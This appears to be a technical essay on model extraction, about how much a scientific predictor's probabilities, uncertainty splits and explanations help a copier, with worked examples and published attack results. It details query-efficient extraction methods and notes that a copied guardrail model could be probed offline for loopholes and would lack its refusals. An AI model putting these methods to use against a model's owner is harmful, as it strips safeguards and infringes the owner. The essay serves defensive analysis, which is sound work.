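# Model extraction through APIs that return calibrated probabilities and explanations

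## What the interface returns and what it means to copy a model

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from its outputs. The model runs on its owner's computers, and users can reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which takes an input and returns an output. The owner keeps the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, but the outputs carry information about the model, and someone who collects enough of them can train a second model to give much the same outputs. The original model is the target, the second model is the copy, and the number of queries a user can or may make is the query budget.

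The number of queries needed to copy a model depends partly on what the API returns. A probability gives more information about the model than a bare "yes", and an explanation can add still more. Limiting these outputs is hard for models built for scientific prediction, because their users have good reasons to want all of them.

### The Scientist AI predictor

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals. Its world model generates theories that could account for the observed data and weights each by how well it fits the data and by a prior that falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Its inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories according to their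 weights. These weights are the Bayesian posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for theories about the world at large, so a neural network approximates the result.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Predictor that takes a statement in natural language, with some context, and returns an estimate of the posterior probability that the statement is true, at a fixed binary precision. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X", so the estimate should concern X itself and not what people would say about it. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements, which are claims that nobody has observed directly but that would help account for the answer. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these and can average over several sets of them to reach its final number. The system can also return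 the latent statements as an explanation trace. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, now develops the design, and in July 2026 it released a safety case, a formal argument that the Predictor would be safe under stated conditions.

The safety case sets requirements for preparing the training data but does not include a finished algorithm. When the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio in 2026, even a rough first version was still only planned. Evidence on how easy it would be to copy such a predictor therefore has to come from other models.

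The developers want the probabilities visible because an answer without them hides the system's uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that if two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, the system should report the averaged probability of harm rather than settle on one theory. Users can then set their own thresholds, but they need precise probabilities to apply them. If the Predictor's number is within 0.02 of the true posterior and a user needs to know whether that posterior is between 0.6 and 0.9, any returned number between 0.62 and 0.88 shows that it is. If the number is rounded to the nearest tenth, the possible error grows to 0.07, and only a displayed 0.7 or 0.8 shows this.

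Explanations are mainly for auditing. A capable model's outputs may not reflect what it has inferred internally, and the trace partly addresses this problem. The Explainer must write out the statements a prediction rests on, and their probabilities feed into the final number, so an inspector can check them. Bengio and colleagues concede in the safety case that this check would miss internal representations that are never expressed as statements.

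An owner may still want to keep the model itself private, for reasons the developers themselves give. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the public statement released with the safety case, excludes deliberate human misuse from the argument. The 2025 proposal warned that users could exploit the system to design bioweapons or tailor propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers. The safety case therefore places a guardrail around the Predictor, and the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number when the estimated risk of releasing the answer passes a threshold. A copy would lack that guardrail. The refusals would leave gaps in the copy's training data, but how well a copy would fill them by generalising is an empirical question, so an owner should probably not rely on the gaps for protection.

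### The output fields

Take one question, with invented numbers. Will a battery cell with a new electrolyte additive keep 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charging cycles at 45 °C? Suppose the target's posterior has come down to two theories. On the first, which has weight 0.8, the additive forms a stable film on the anode and the cell passes with probability 0.9. On the second, with weight 0.2, no stable film forms and the cell passes with probability 0.05. The averaged prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73. An interface can return more or less of this:

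| Output field | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Text answer | "Yes" |
| Rounded probability | 0.7 |
| Full probability | 0.73, to the model's full precision |
| Divided uncertainty | 0.73, with 41% of the variance from chance and 59% from lack of knowledge |
| Explanation | 0.73, because a stable film probably forms (0.8); the cell passes with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.05 if it does not |

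The text answer, without its hedging words, is a hard label, which gives only the most likely answer. A soft label gives the probability of each possible answer. For a yes/no statement, one number is enough, since the probability of "no" follows from the probability of "yes". For a question with five possible answers, such as which part of the cell fails first, the soft label contains four independent numbers.

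Uncertainty has two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the thing predicted (cells vary even within a batch), and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge (there are too few tests of the additive to tell which theory holds). A common way to separate them uses the variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes/no outcome with probability p. Here the total is 0.73 × 0.27 = 0.1971. The average variance within the two theories is 0.0815, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.1156 comes from the disagreement between the theories and is the epistemic part. If both theories had predicted 0.73, the probability would have been the same but the epistemic part would have been zero, so the split gives information that the probability alone does not.

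The full probability with its split still doesn't determine the target, because it supplies only two of the three numbers that describe the target on this question (one weight and two conditional probabilities). The explanation in the last row supplies all three, so one query in effect answers several questions.

This ordering holds for the example but not necessarily in general. An explanation that only ranks temperature above additive concentration would reveal less than the one in the table. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and found no family of explanations uniformly unsafe. Another field, easily confused with epistemic uncertainty, is the confidence interval around the probability itself, which Bengio described in the interview. The system uses it to report how reliable its estimate is. The 2025 proposal ties such an interval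 to error from limited computing power, whereas disagreement among theories comes from limited data.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the statements it rates are true. Suppose it assigns a probability of 70% to each of 200 statements. If about 140 are true, it is calibrated at that level. If only 110 are true, it is overconfident, because the actual frequency is 55%.

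A predictor can be calibrated without being useful. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cells pass the test. A predictor that returns 60% for every cell is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cells are more likely to pass. A second predictor returns 90% for 500 of the cells, of which 450 pass, and 30% for the other 500, of which 150 pass. It is also calibrated, and it separates the cells by how likely they are to pass. A copier learns nothing from the first predictor after the first query, but each answer from the second helps show how it separates the cells. The information leaks through the way the probabilities vary between queries, and calibration guarantees only that this variation reflects real differences in how often cells pass.

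The safety case requires more than calibration on average. A query counts as a failure if the Predictor is nearly certain and the true posterior is not. At a tolerance of 0.1, for instance, the Predictor fails if it returns more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. Any change an owner makes to the outputs for security can cause such failures as well as disturb average calibration.

### What counts as a copy

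Model extraction differs from stealing the weights. Someone who breaks into the owner's servers gets the exact weights, whatever fields the API returns. A copier only queries the model, and queries alone cannot recover the exact weights of most networks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, explain why for networks built from rectified linear units, a standard type of artificial neuron. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Many sets of weights therefore produce identical outputs. A copier can at best find one of these sets, but any of them does the target's job equally well.

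Distillation uses the same training procedure as extraction, in which one model trains on the probabilities that another produces. Developers routinely use it to get smaller or more specialised models. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal, for example, mentions distilling a narrow system from a general one to limit what an AI agent can do. Distillation becomes extraction when the target's owner has not allowed it.

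Copiers also want different things. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims:

- Task accuracy is the probability that the copy's top answer is correct, over questions drawn from the real task.
- Fidelity is the probability that the copy agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right, over some chosen set of questions.
- Functional equivalence requires the copy's output to equal the target's on every possible input.

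Suppose the target answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A copy that answers all 100 correctly has higher task accuracy than the target but only 80% fidelity, because it disagrees with the target on the 20 questions the target gets wrong. A copy that reproduces all 100 answers, including the mistakes, has 100% fidelity and 80% accuracy. Even this second copy may fall well short of functional equivalence. It might return 0.95 where the target returns 0.73, a difference that comparing yes/no answers would not reveal, or it might diverge at 60 °C, a temperature none of the 100 questions covered. The difference in probabilities matters for a calibrated predictor because a copy can match every hard label and still lose the calibration that made the target worth consulting. Jagielski and colleagues measured fidelity only by label agreement. Tests of copies of a scientific predictor should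 also compare the probabilities.

Extracting a functionally equivalent copy is infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 256 values and 15 neurons, that is 256^5, or about a trillion queries. But they designed these networks to be hard to extract, and they also recovered ordinary two-layer networks directly from high-precision outputs. The result rules out an efficient general method, but it doesn't mean that any given model is safe from extraction.

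Whether the owner should worry more about task accuracy or fidelity depends on the copier's motive. Someone who wants a free substitute, or who wants the predictor's knowledge for a harmful purpose, needs task accuracy, perhaps only in one narrow field. Fidelity matters more to someone preparing another attack. Scientist AI's developers also intend the Predictor to serve as a guardrail that vets other AI systems' actions, and Bengio said in the interview that an agent trained separately on data about a guardrail's past answers might find a loophole in it. A copy that reproduced even the Predictor's mistakes would let someone search for such loopholes without sending the owner any more queries.

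### Marginal leakage

An owner deciding whether to return a field needs to know what that field adds. Oksuz and colleagues define the quantity for explanations, and the same definition works for any output field:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the success of the copier A, K is the copier's background knowledge, and Q is the query budget. The interface returns the output o anyway, and e is the extra field. The difference Δ is the marginal leakage. Success can be measured as fidelity at a fixed budget or as the number of queries saved in reaching a fixed fidelity. If M measures error instead, the sign of Δ flips.

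In an invented example, a copier who trains only on public battery data, with no queries, reaches 80% fidelity. After 10,000 queries, fidelity is 84% for hard labels, 90% for full probabilities, 89% for hard labels with explanations, and 91% for probabilities with explanations. Reporting the last result as "91% extracted" would wrongly attribute to the interface the 80 points the copier had before the first query. Returning probabilities instead of hard labels adds 6 points. Adding explanations gains 5 points with hard labels but only 1 with probabilities. How much a field leaks depends on which other fields are returned with it, so an owner has to test the combination the interface actually offers.

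The budget should also be held fixed because a copier can estimate some explanations without receiving any, for instance by asking the battery question at 45 °C and again at 46 °C and comparing the probabilities. An interface that returns the sensitivity to temperature directly saves the copier the second query, and Δ should count that saving.

Much of the published evidence does not isolate Δ. Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies change the optimiser, the query strategy or the copy's architecture at the same time as they add the explanation, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation. They also object that researchers use the label "black-box" both for APIs that return only hard labels and for APIs that return exact gradients. Both kinds of API hide the weights, but exact gradients give the copier far more information.

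The measure suits the owner's decision because the owner controls the output fields but not the copier's skill or the available public data. But the owner also has to consider the baseline. If hard labels alone already give a copier 95% fidelity, every further field will have a small Δ, and withholding those fields would harm honest users a lot and protect very little. The owner would then have to limit who can query the model, and how often.

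## How much a probability reveals beyond the answer

### What a text answer already gives away

How much a displayed probability adds to a text answer depends on how the interface produces the text. In the earlier battery question, for example, the target's probability of "yes" is 0.73.

An interface that displays a probability reveals it in one query. If the interface instead samples each answer independently, returning "yes" with probability 0.73, for example, the probability has to be estimated from repeated queries. The share of "yes" among n answers estimates the probability p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A standard error of 0.01 therefore requires about 1,970 answers when p is 0.73 and 2,500 when p is 0.5.

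If the interface instead always returns the more likely answer, repeating a question gives the copier no new information. A "yes" shows only that the probability is above 0.5, and the copier has to vary the question to learn more.

The text may also state the probability. If the system writes "about 70%", the copier's estimate is off by 0.03, whereas an estimate from a single sampled "yes" or "no" is typically off by 0.44. Stating the probability in the text therefore removes most of the difference between returning text and returning the probability itself. An interface to a language model may also return the probability of each token (a word or part of a word), which can expose the same number.

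A model's owner has to define "text answer" before measuring how much more the probability field reveals. Marginal leakage measured against sampled answers doesn't apply to an interface that always returns the more likely option, or to one whose text expresses uncertainty.

In practice, a copier would rarely ask one question 2,500 times, because it is more efficient to ask many different questions and let training average out the noise. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) calculated how much seeing probabilities reduces the number of queries needed in that case. Their target has S possible questions and A possible answers to each, and it samples a new answer each time it is asked. They measured the copy's error by total variation, which for a yes/no question is the absolute difference between the copy's probability and the target's,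 averaged over the questions.

| What each query returns | Worst-case error after n queries | Queries for an error of 0.01 (1,000 questions, five answers each) |
|---|---|---|
| A sampled answer | √(SA/n) | 50,000,000 |
| The sampled answer and its probability | SA/n | 500,000 |
| The probabilities of all answers | S/n | 100,000 |

The last column ignores the constants and logarithms in the bounds, so only the ratios mean much. The copier in this setting also cannot generalise from one question to another. Real copies can, so real budgets would be far smaller. The difference in how the rows scale probably does carry over. Halving the error takes four times as many sampled answers but only twice as many probabilities, so probabilities save more queries when the copy has to be more exact. For yes/no questions, the bottom two rows are the same case.

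Zhao and Zhu also proved that the gap narrows if the target is nearly certain of every answer, because there is little noise to average out. A predictor for open scientific questions will often return intermediate probabilities such as 0.73, which reveal the most beyond the answer itself.

### Solving for a simple model

For some models a copier can skip training, because exact probabilities amount to equations in the model's parameters. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no prediction in the sciences, is the simplest case. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the sum z into a probability:

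z = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b  and  p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Solving the second equation for z gives log(p/(1 − p)), the logit of p. A copier who chose the inputs and sees p can compute z, so each probability gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with 100 features has 101 unknowns, so 101 exact probabilities determine the whole model, provided no equation follows from the others.

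Suppose a battery model has only two features, temperature and additive concentration, each scaled so that 0 is a baseline and 1 is a higher setting. It returns 0.73 at the baseline, 0.50 at the higher temperature and 0.88 at the higher concentration. The logits are 0.99, 0 and 1.99, so b is 0.99, the temperature weight is −0.99 and the concentration weight is 1.00. The copier can then calculate, without querying the model, that z is 1.00 and p is 0.73 when temperature and concentration are both at the higher setting.

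Hard labels reveal much less than probabilities because they change only where z crosses zero. To find that boundary, the copier starts with one input that gets "yes" and another that gets "no", queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Twenty queries shrink the interval about a millionfold. Determining a flat boundary in 100 dimensions takes 100 boundary points, so the copier needs about 2,000 queries, twenty times as many as with probabilities.

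Even then the copier doesn't have the whole model. Doubling every weight and the constant doubles z everywhere but never changes its sign, so the original and the doubled model give identical labels. But where the original returns a probability of 0.73, the doubled model returns 0.88. Withholding probabilities still does little to protect so simple a model, because the copier is missing only the scale of the weights and constant, and could calculate it from a single exact probability away from the boundary. A copier with enough recorded test outcomes could also estimate the scale without any probabilities from the target.

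Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried both approaches on models they had trained on public data. The table gives the average number of queries and how often the copy's answers matched the target's.

| Target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries, 100% match | 827 queries, over 99% match |
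| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries, 100% match | 26,000 queries, over 99.9% match |
| Neural network with 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries, over 99.9% match | 108,200 queries, about 99% match |

For the two-class models, the copied probabilities also differed from the target's by less than a billionth. The copier chose the 827 label queries near the copy's current boundary and updated that boundary as the answers came in. Locating the target's boundary precisely by repeated halving took about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many as equation solving.

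Tramèr and colleagues then attacked models in their own accounts on two commercial services. At Amazon, copying a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries, and copying one that predicted income took 1,485. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so the attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. At BigML, copying a decision tree for credit risk took 1,150 queries, and copying one trained on a survey about steak took 4,013. All four copies matched their targets on every input tested.

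The decision trees leaked information differently. A tree sorts inputs into groups through a series of splits, and every input in a group gets the same answer and confidence value. There is no smooth formula to solve, but the copier can use the confidence value to identify the group, changing one feature at a time to see when the value changes. This recovered a tax-data tree perfectly because each of its 318 groups had a unique confidence value. On the steak tree, where 193 groups shared 28 values, the basic version of the attack reached only 92% agreement on test data. A distinctive output can therefore help a copier even if it is not a good probability.

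These results are ten years old, and most of the targets were tiny. For the largest, a face-recognition regression with 412,160 parameters, one equation for every ten unknown parameters was still enough to produce a copy whose probabilities were within roughly 0.001 of the target's. Rounding the probabilities makes each equation approximate, which weakened the attack but did not stop it.

### Training a neural network on probabilities

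Large neural networks have too many parameters for this kind of equation solving, so copiers usually train a copy instead. The copier queries the target on a set of inputs and adjusts the copy to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the target's probability for each answer and q is the copy's. With soft labels, this loss is smallest when q equals p. A hard label replaces p with 1 for the top answer and 0 for the others. The loss then pushes q for the top answer towards 1 even where the target's probability was 0.73, and only conflicting labels on similar inputs counteract this. A hard label also omits how the remaining answers compare.

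Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, report a comparison that holds the target and the number of queries fixed. They used an image generator to make 200,000 synthetic pictures from the class names, trained a copy on them, and then queried the target on some of the pictures. The figures below are task accuracies in percent.

| Data set | Queries | Target | Copy from hard labels | Copy from soft labels |
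|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 5,000 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 150,000 | 79.9 | 60.5 | 72.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6 | 46.0 | 58.5 |
| ImageYellow (a subset of ImageNet) | 50 | 90.8 | 64.1 | 82.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the copy had reached 80.6% before its first query. Using 5,000 hard labels added about one point, and using 5,000 soft labels instead added about eight. At face value, the probabilities therefore add about seven points beyond what the hard labels provide.

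The paper's figures are not fully consistent. One passage gives 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries without stating which kind of label produced it. An 18-point gain from 50 soft labels on ImageYellow is also hard to attribute to the labels alone, so the training may have differed in other ways. Soft labels plausibly improve the copied model, but the size of the improvement is too uncertain for a model owner to plan around.

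Jagielski and colleagues worked at a scale closer to a commercial system, copying an image classifier with 193 million parameters that was trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The copier had only the public ImageNet pictures, and the baseline was a copy trained on ImageNet's own labels. The experiment therefore measures how much the target's probabilities improve on good public labels, not on the target's own hard labels. With a tenth of the pictures (about 130,000 queries), using the probabilities raised fidelity over the top five answers from 85.0% to 86.4% for the larger of two copies. With all 1.3 million pictures, fidelity rose from 95.1% to 96.2%.

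The small size of the gain, little more than a point, depends on the public labels. The target's answers would help a copier much more in fields where no such labels exist, which is where an owner would most want to protect a scientific predictor. Returning the top five probabilities instead of all 1,000 made almost no difference, with fidelities of 86.7% and 95.9%.

The copier's own data can matter more than what the API returns. In another of their experiments, on CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 86.5% accuracy with 4,000 queries, while a method that also learned from unlabelled pictures reached 88.0% with 250 queries. Those pictures came from the target's training set, which few copiers would have, but unlabelled data are easy to find in many sciences.

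A trained copy can also match its target only so closely. Jagielski and colleagues copied a clothing classifier several times while controlling the random choices made in training. Even with the same random choices as the target, a copy reached only 93.7% fidelity on ordinary test pictures and 65.7% on random noise. A trained copy may be good enough for someone who wants the answers, but training is a poor way to achieve functional equivalence.

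Theoretical evidence also suggests that a copier can learn as well from hard labels as from soft ones. According to *Distilling Double Descent* (2021), a target's hard labels suffice if they approximately preserve the margins between the true class probabilities, and part of the remaining error shrinks as the copier collects more inputs. Withholding probabilities may therefore achieve little against a copier who wants only task accuracy and has a large query budget. But the argument concerns targets whose soft labels are poor estimates of the true probabilities, while a calibrated predictor's soft labels are supposed to be good estimates.

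### Whether a calibrated target is a better teacher

Calibration might make a model easier to copy if a copy learns better from more accurate probabilities. The available evidence comes from ordinary distillation, where researchers call the target the teacher and the copy the student.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, trained students from 17 teachers on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variance in accuracy for two types of student, while the teacher's own accuracy explained 68% and 56%. But the teachers differed in many ways besides calibration, so the correlation doesn't establish that calibration caused the differences in student accuracy.

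A more direct test changes one teacher's calibration without changing its answers. Kim and colleagues did this by temperature scaling, which divides the teacher's logits by the same number (here 1.5) to make overconfident probabilities less extreme while keeping their order. Students usually improved slightly. In 17 of 22 comparisons on CIFAR-100, the change was under one percentage point, and in one of those the student got slightly worse. The largest gain there was 2.2 points. On ImageNet, one student gained three points, but with the unscaled teacher it had been less accurate than with no teacher.

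Calibration may not be the reason for these gains. In one case, the scaling made the teacher underconfident and raised its calibration error by the study's main measure, yet the student still improved. Kim and colleagues also trained the student on the true labels, which act like answers given with 100% confidence, and they suggest that mild probabilities balance these labels. A copier often has no true labels, so this benefit may not carry over to extraction.

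The effect on the student's calibration matters more for a scientific predictor. In one pairing, scaling the teacher cut the student's overconfidence from 11.1 to 2.9 percentage points. Someone who trains a copy on calibrated probabilities can expect it to learn some of the calibration as well as the answers.

Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, also found that large teachers can be too overconfident for a student to imitate well, and that larger teachers produced better students once calibrated. But a badly calibrated interface is not necessarily safe, because Mishra (2023), in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*, obtained calibrated students from uncalibrated teachers by altering and mixing the training images.

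There is also a mathematical reason to expect little protection from poor calibration. Anyone who has the full probabilities and knows the temperature can undo the scaling exactly, so at full precision the calibrated and uncalibrated outputs contain the same information about the model. Calibration saves the copier from having to find the right temperature, which requires some recorded outcomes. Leaving the probabilities uncalibrated would deprive honest users of the main thing they came for.

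### Recovering parameters from labels alone

Withholding probabilities would be a much weaker defence if a copier could recover a network's parameters from hard labels. Cryptographers have made progress on this since 2024 by extending methods they first developed for exact logits.

Those methods work because a network built from rectified linear units computes a linear function within each of many regions of the input space, and the slope changes wherever a neuron switches on or off. A copier who sees exact logits can detect these changes, each of which gives information about one neuron's weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks of this kind on networks with up to eight hidden layers of 256 neurons. All of them needed logits at 64-bit precision, which is far more than any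 user needs to read a probability.

An attacker who sees only hard labels cannot measure the slopes but can still locate the boundary between two answers. The boundary is flat within each region and bends where a neuron switches, so its shape also contains information about the weights. A bend does not directly reveal the sign, meaning the side on which the neuron is active. Chen and colleagues published the first attack to use labels alone in this way, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024). They reported copying a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, though Carlini and colleagues point out that none of the networks in that paper had more than four hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues had to guess the signs, and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron.

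Carlini and colleagues then described a method whose queries and computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. They reported recovering all 935,370 parameters of an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers. Ito, Miura and Todo qualified that result in two later papers. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, because the copier has to find an input that switches it off, which becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) notes that when Carlini and colleagues tested the sign step on trained networks, they had access to the networks' internal states, which a real copier would not have.

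Ito and colleagues replaced that step with a calculation on data the copier has already collected, so the step usually needs no further queries. They describe their attack as the first complete one on trained deep networks that uses only labels. The target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each and classified small pictures of digits or clothes. The copies agreed with their targets on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these were random noise, so the figure does not directly measure agreement on real pictures.

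The attack also assumes that the copier knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any list of real numbers as an input, and that the network is fully connected and computes at high precision. Judging by their titles, two papers from September 2026 address the first assumption: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*.

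A predictor that reads statements in natural language is a very different target. Its inputs are words, so the copier can't try a midpoint between two statements. It would also have vastly more neurons. For now, training on the outputs is the more realistic threat. Labels don't determine the probabilities in a deep network, just as they don't in logistic regression. Ito and colleagues note that multiplying all the logits by a positive number, or adding the same function of the input to each of them, leaves every label unchanged.

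## How much the division of uncertainty reveals

### Two kinds of 50%

The battery example divided the uncertainty by variance. Machine-learning papers more often use entropy, which for a yes/no statement with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. Dividing it requires a target that makes several predictions for the same input. An ensemble does so through its members, which are separately trained networks, and a Bayesian model does so through the different parameter values that its data leave possible. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, give the division as

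total entropy = expected entropy of the members + mutual information

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble members' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the expected entropy, which is the average of the members' own entropies. The epistemic part is the mutual information between the prediction and the model's parameters. It measures how much we would learn about the answer from knowing the right parameters, and it is zero when all the members agree.

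Suppose an ensemble assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two statements. The first is that a fair coin will land heads, and every member returns 0.5. The second is a disputed claim, for which half the members return 0.9 and half return 0.1.

| | Fair coin | Disputed question |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric part | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

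By variance, the uncertainty about the disputed question is 64% epistemic rather than 53%, so an interface has to state which measure it uses.

For a yes/no statement, the division adds only one number to the full probability, because the total can be calculated from the probability. The total also narrows the probability to at most two values. In the battery example, a total variance of 0.1971 means p is either 0.73 or 0.27, and the text answer "yes" shows that it is 0.73. An interface that rounds the probability to 0.7 but returns the exact total therefore reveals the exact probability.

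The extra number doesn't identify the members' predictions. If 32% of the members returned 0, 32% returned 1 and the other 36% returned 0.5, the probability and the variance split would be the same as for the disputed question.

### Choosing which answers to train on

A copier could use the division to choose which answers to train on, to choose later queries, or to train a copy that reproduces the target's uncertainty. Researchers have tested only the choice of queries in extraction experiments, where the copier used the copy's uncertainty, not the target's. The evidence on the other two uses comes from ordinary distillation, in which the researchers had full access to the teacher. No published extraction experiment seems to have given the copier a target's division of uncertainty. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) sorts attacks by how the information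 gets out (queries, data resources, side channels and gradients) and has no separate category for uncertainty outputs.

The target's 0.5 for the coin is correct and worth learning, but its 0.5 for the disputed question mostly reflects missing information, so a copier who wants task accuracy might do better to leave that answer out of the training data. Filtering can improve the training, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the copier has already made the query by then. A copier who wants fidelity would keep the answer.

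Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, tried such a filter on language models. They ran the teacher several times with random neurons switched off and used the mutual information across the runs to measure its epistemic uncertainty. Training skipped an example when the teacher's uncertainty was high compared with its past values and the student's was low. With the researchers' own loss function, the filter raised each of the five students' average scores, by 0.46 to 2.90 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. With the usual distillation loss, which is equivalent to the cross-entropy a copier would normally minimise, it lowered all five averages, by 0.05 to 3.91 points.

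It is also unclear whether the filter removed bad answers. The teacher's factuality score was 25.2 on the examples the filter skipped and 28.6 on the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. The full method worked best with unreliable teachers and much smaller students, and it only tied with a simpler method when the teacher was strong and well calibrated. A calibrated scientific predictor is closer to the strong, well-calibrated teacher, so I expect filtering to help little there.

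### Choosing the next query

A copier who chooses each query based on earlier answers is doing active learning. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) showed that any active-learning method that can make up its own inputs also works as an extraction attack, with the same number of queries. One such method is repeated halving, which needs about ten queries to locate a threshold on a single feature as precisely as roughly 1,000 random queries would.

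The same paper tested the idea on kernel support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. The copier generated random candidate inputs, queried the one closest to the current copy's boundary, and retrained. Using only labels, this improved on the efficiency of Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive method by a factor of 5 to 224. For decision trees and random forests, the efficiency was only comparable to that of earlier attacks.

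Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, applied active learning to neural networks that returned only labels. Their attack starts from a public data set and selects the inputs on which the copy's prediction has the highest entropy. It then narrows these to a varied subset, and finally to those most like earlier queries that the copy still gets wrong. With 1,863 pictures of handwritten letters as queries, a copy of a digit classifier reached 74.0% accuracy, against 52.6% for the best of five other selection methods given the same number of queries. The target's accuracy was 90.8%. For a news classifier, 1,070 queries gave 87.0% against 76.4%. One of the five other methods selected by entropy alone, so the copy's uncertainty was useful but did not explain all of the advantage.

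Some doubt remains about how much of this success comes from clever querying. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) argues that extraction studies largely measure the value of the data the attacker already has, and that the active learning literature itself reports smaller savings in comparable settings.

Neither attack used the target's uncertainty, and it isn't obvious that doing so would have helped much. The target's epistemic uncertainty is about the world, but a copier choosing queries needs to know where the copy's answers still differ from the target's. The target may have no uncertainty about an answer that the copy can't predict. The API also returns the division only with the answer, so a copier using it to choose queries would have to assume that similar questions have similar uncertainty. The division could still help a copier who wants task accuracy to stop querying topics where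 the target's epistemic uncertainty is high, but nobody seems to have measured how many queries that would save.

A copier can estimate the more relevant quantity without help from the interface by training several copies and looking for inputs on which they disagree. *Army of Thieves* (2023) uses an ensemble of copies to select queries this way, but the estimate may be poor. In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models* (2023), Pape, Däubener and colleagues trained several kinds of ensemble and Bayesian copies on a target's labels and found that most of them made nearly identical predictions by the end of training. Six copies with different architectures kept more of their disagreement. Averaging those six raised fidelity from 85.2% to 87.0% for the smallest image classifier and from 93.7% to 94.1% for the largest. They did not use the disagreement to choose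 queries, so it could still be useful for that purpose, even though their results show that the signal is often weak.

### Copying the target's doubt

An ensemble of copies is a much worse substitute when the copier wants to reproduce the target's own uncertainty. If every copy trains on the target's answer of 0.5 to the disputed question, then with enough training they all return 0.5 and stop disagreeing, just as they do for the coin. Their agreement reflects how well they have learned the target's output, and the disagreement among the target's members is lost. A copier with enough of the original scientific data could train an ensemble on that instead, but would then have much less need of the target.

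The division supplies this information directly, and experiments by Malinin and colleagues give some idea of how useful it is. They trained ensembles of 100 image classifiers and distilled each ensemble in two ways. One student learned only the members' average probabilities, while the other learned from every member's probabilities and represented their spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of probabilities. In the table, detection is how often a student was more uncertain about an unfamiliar picture of a scene than about a familiar kind of picture.

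| Data set | Student | Errors | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average only | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | All members | 7.3% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average only | 28.0% | 8.2% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | All members | 27.9% | 4.9% | 83.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Average only | 38.3% | 14.8% | 68.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All members | 37.6% | 7.2% | 70.4% |

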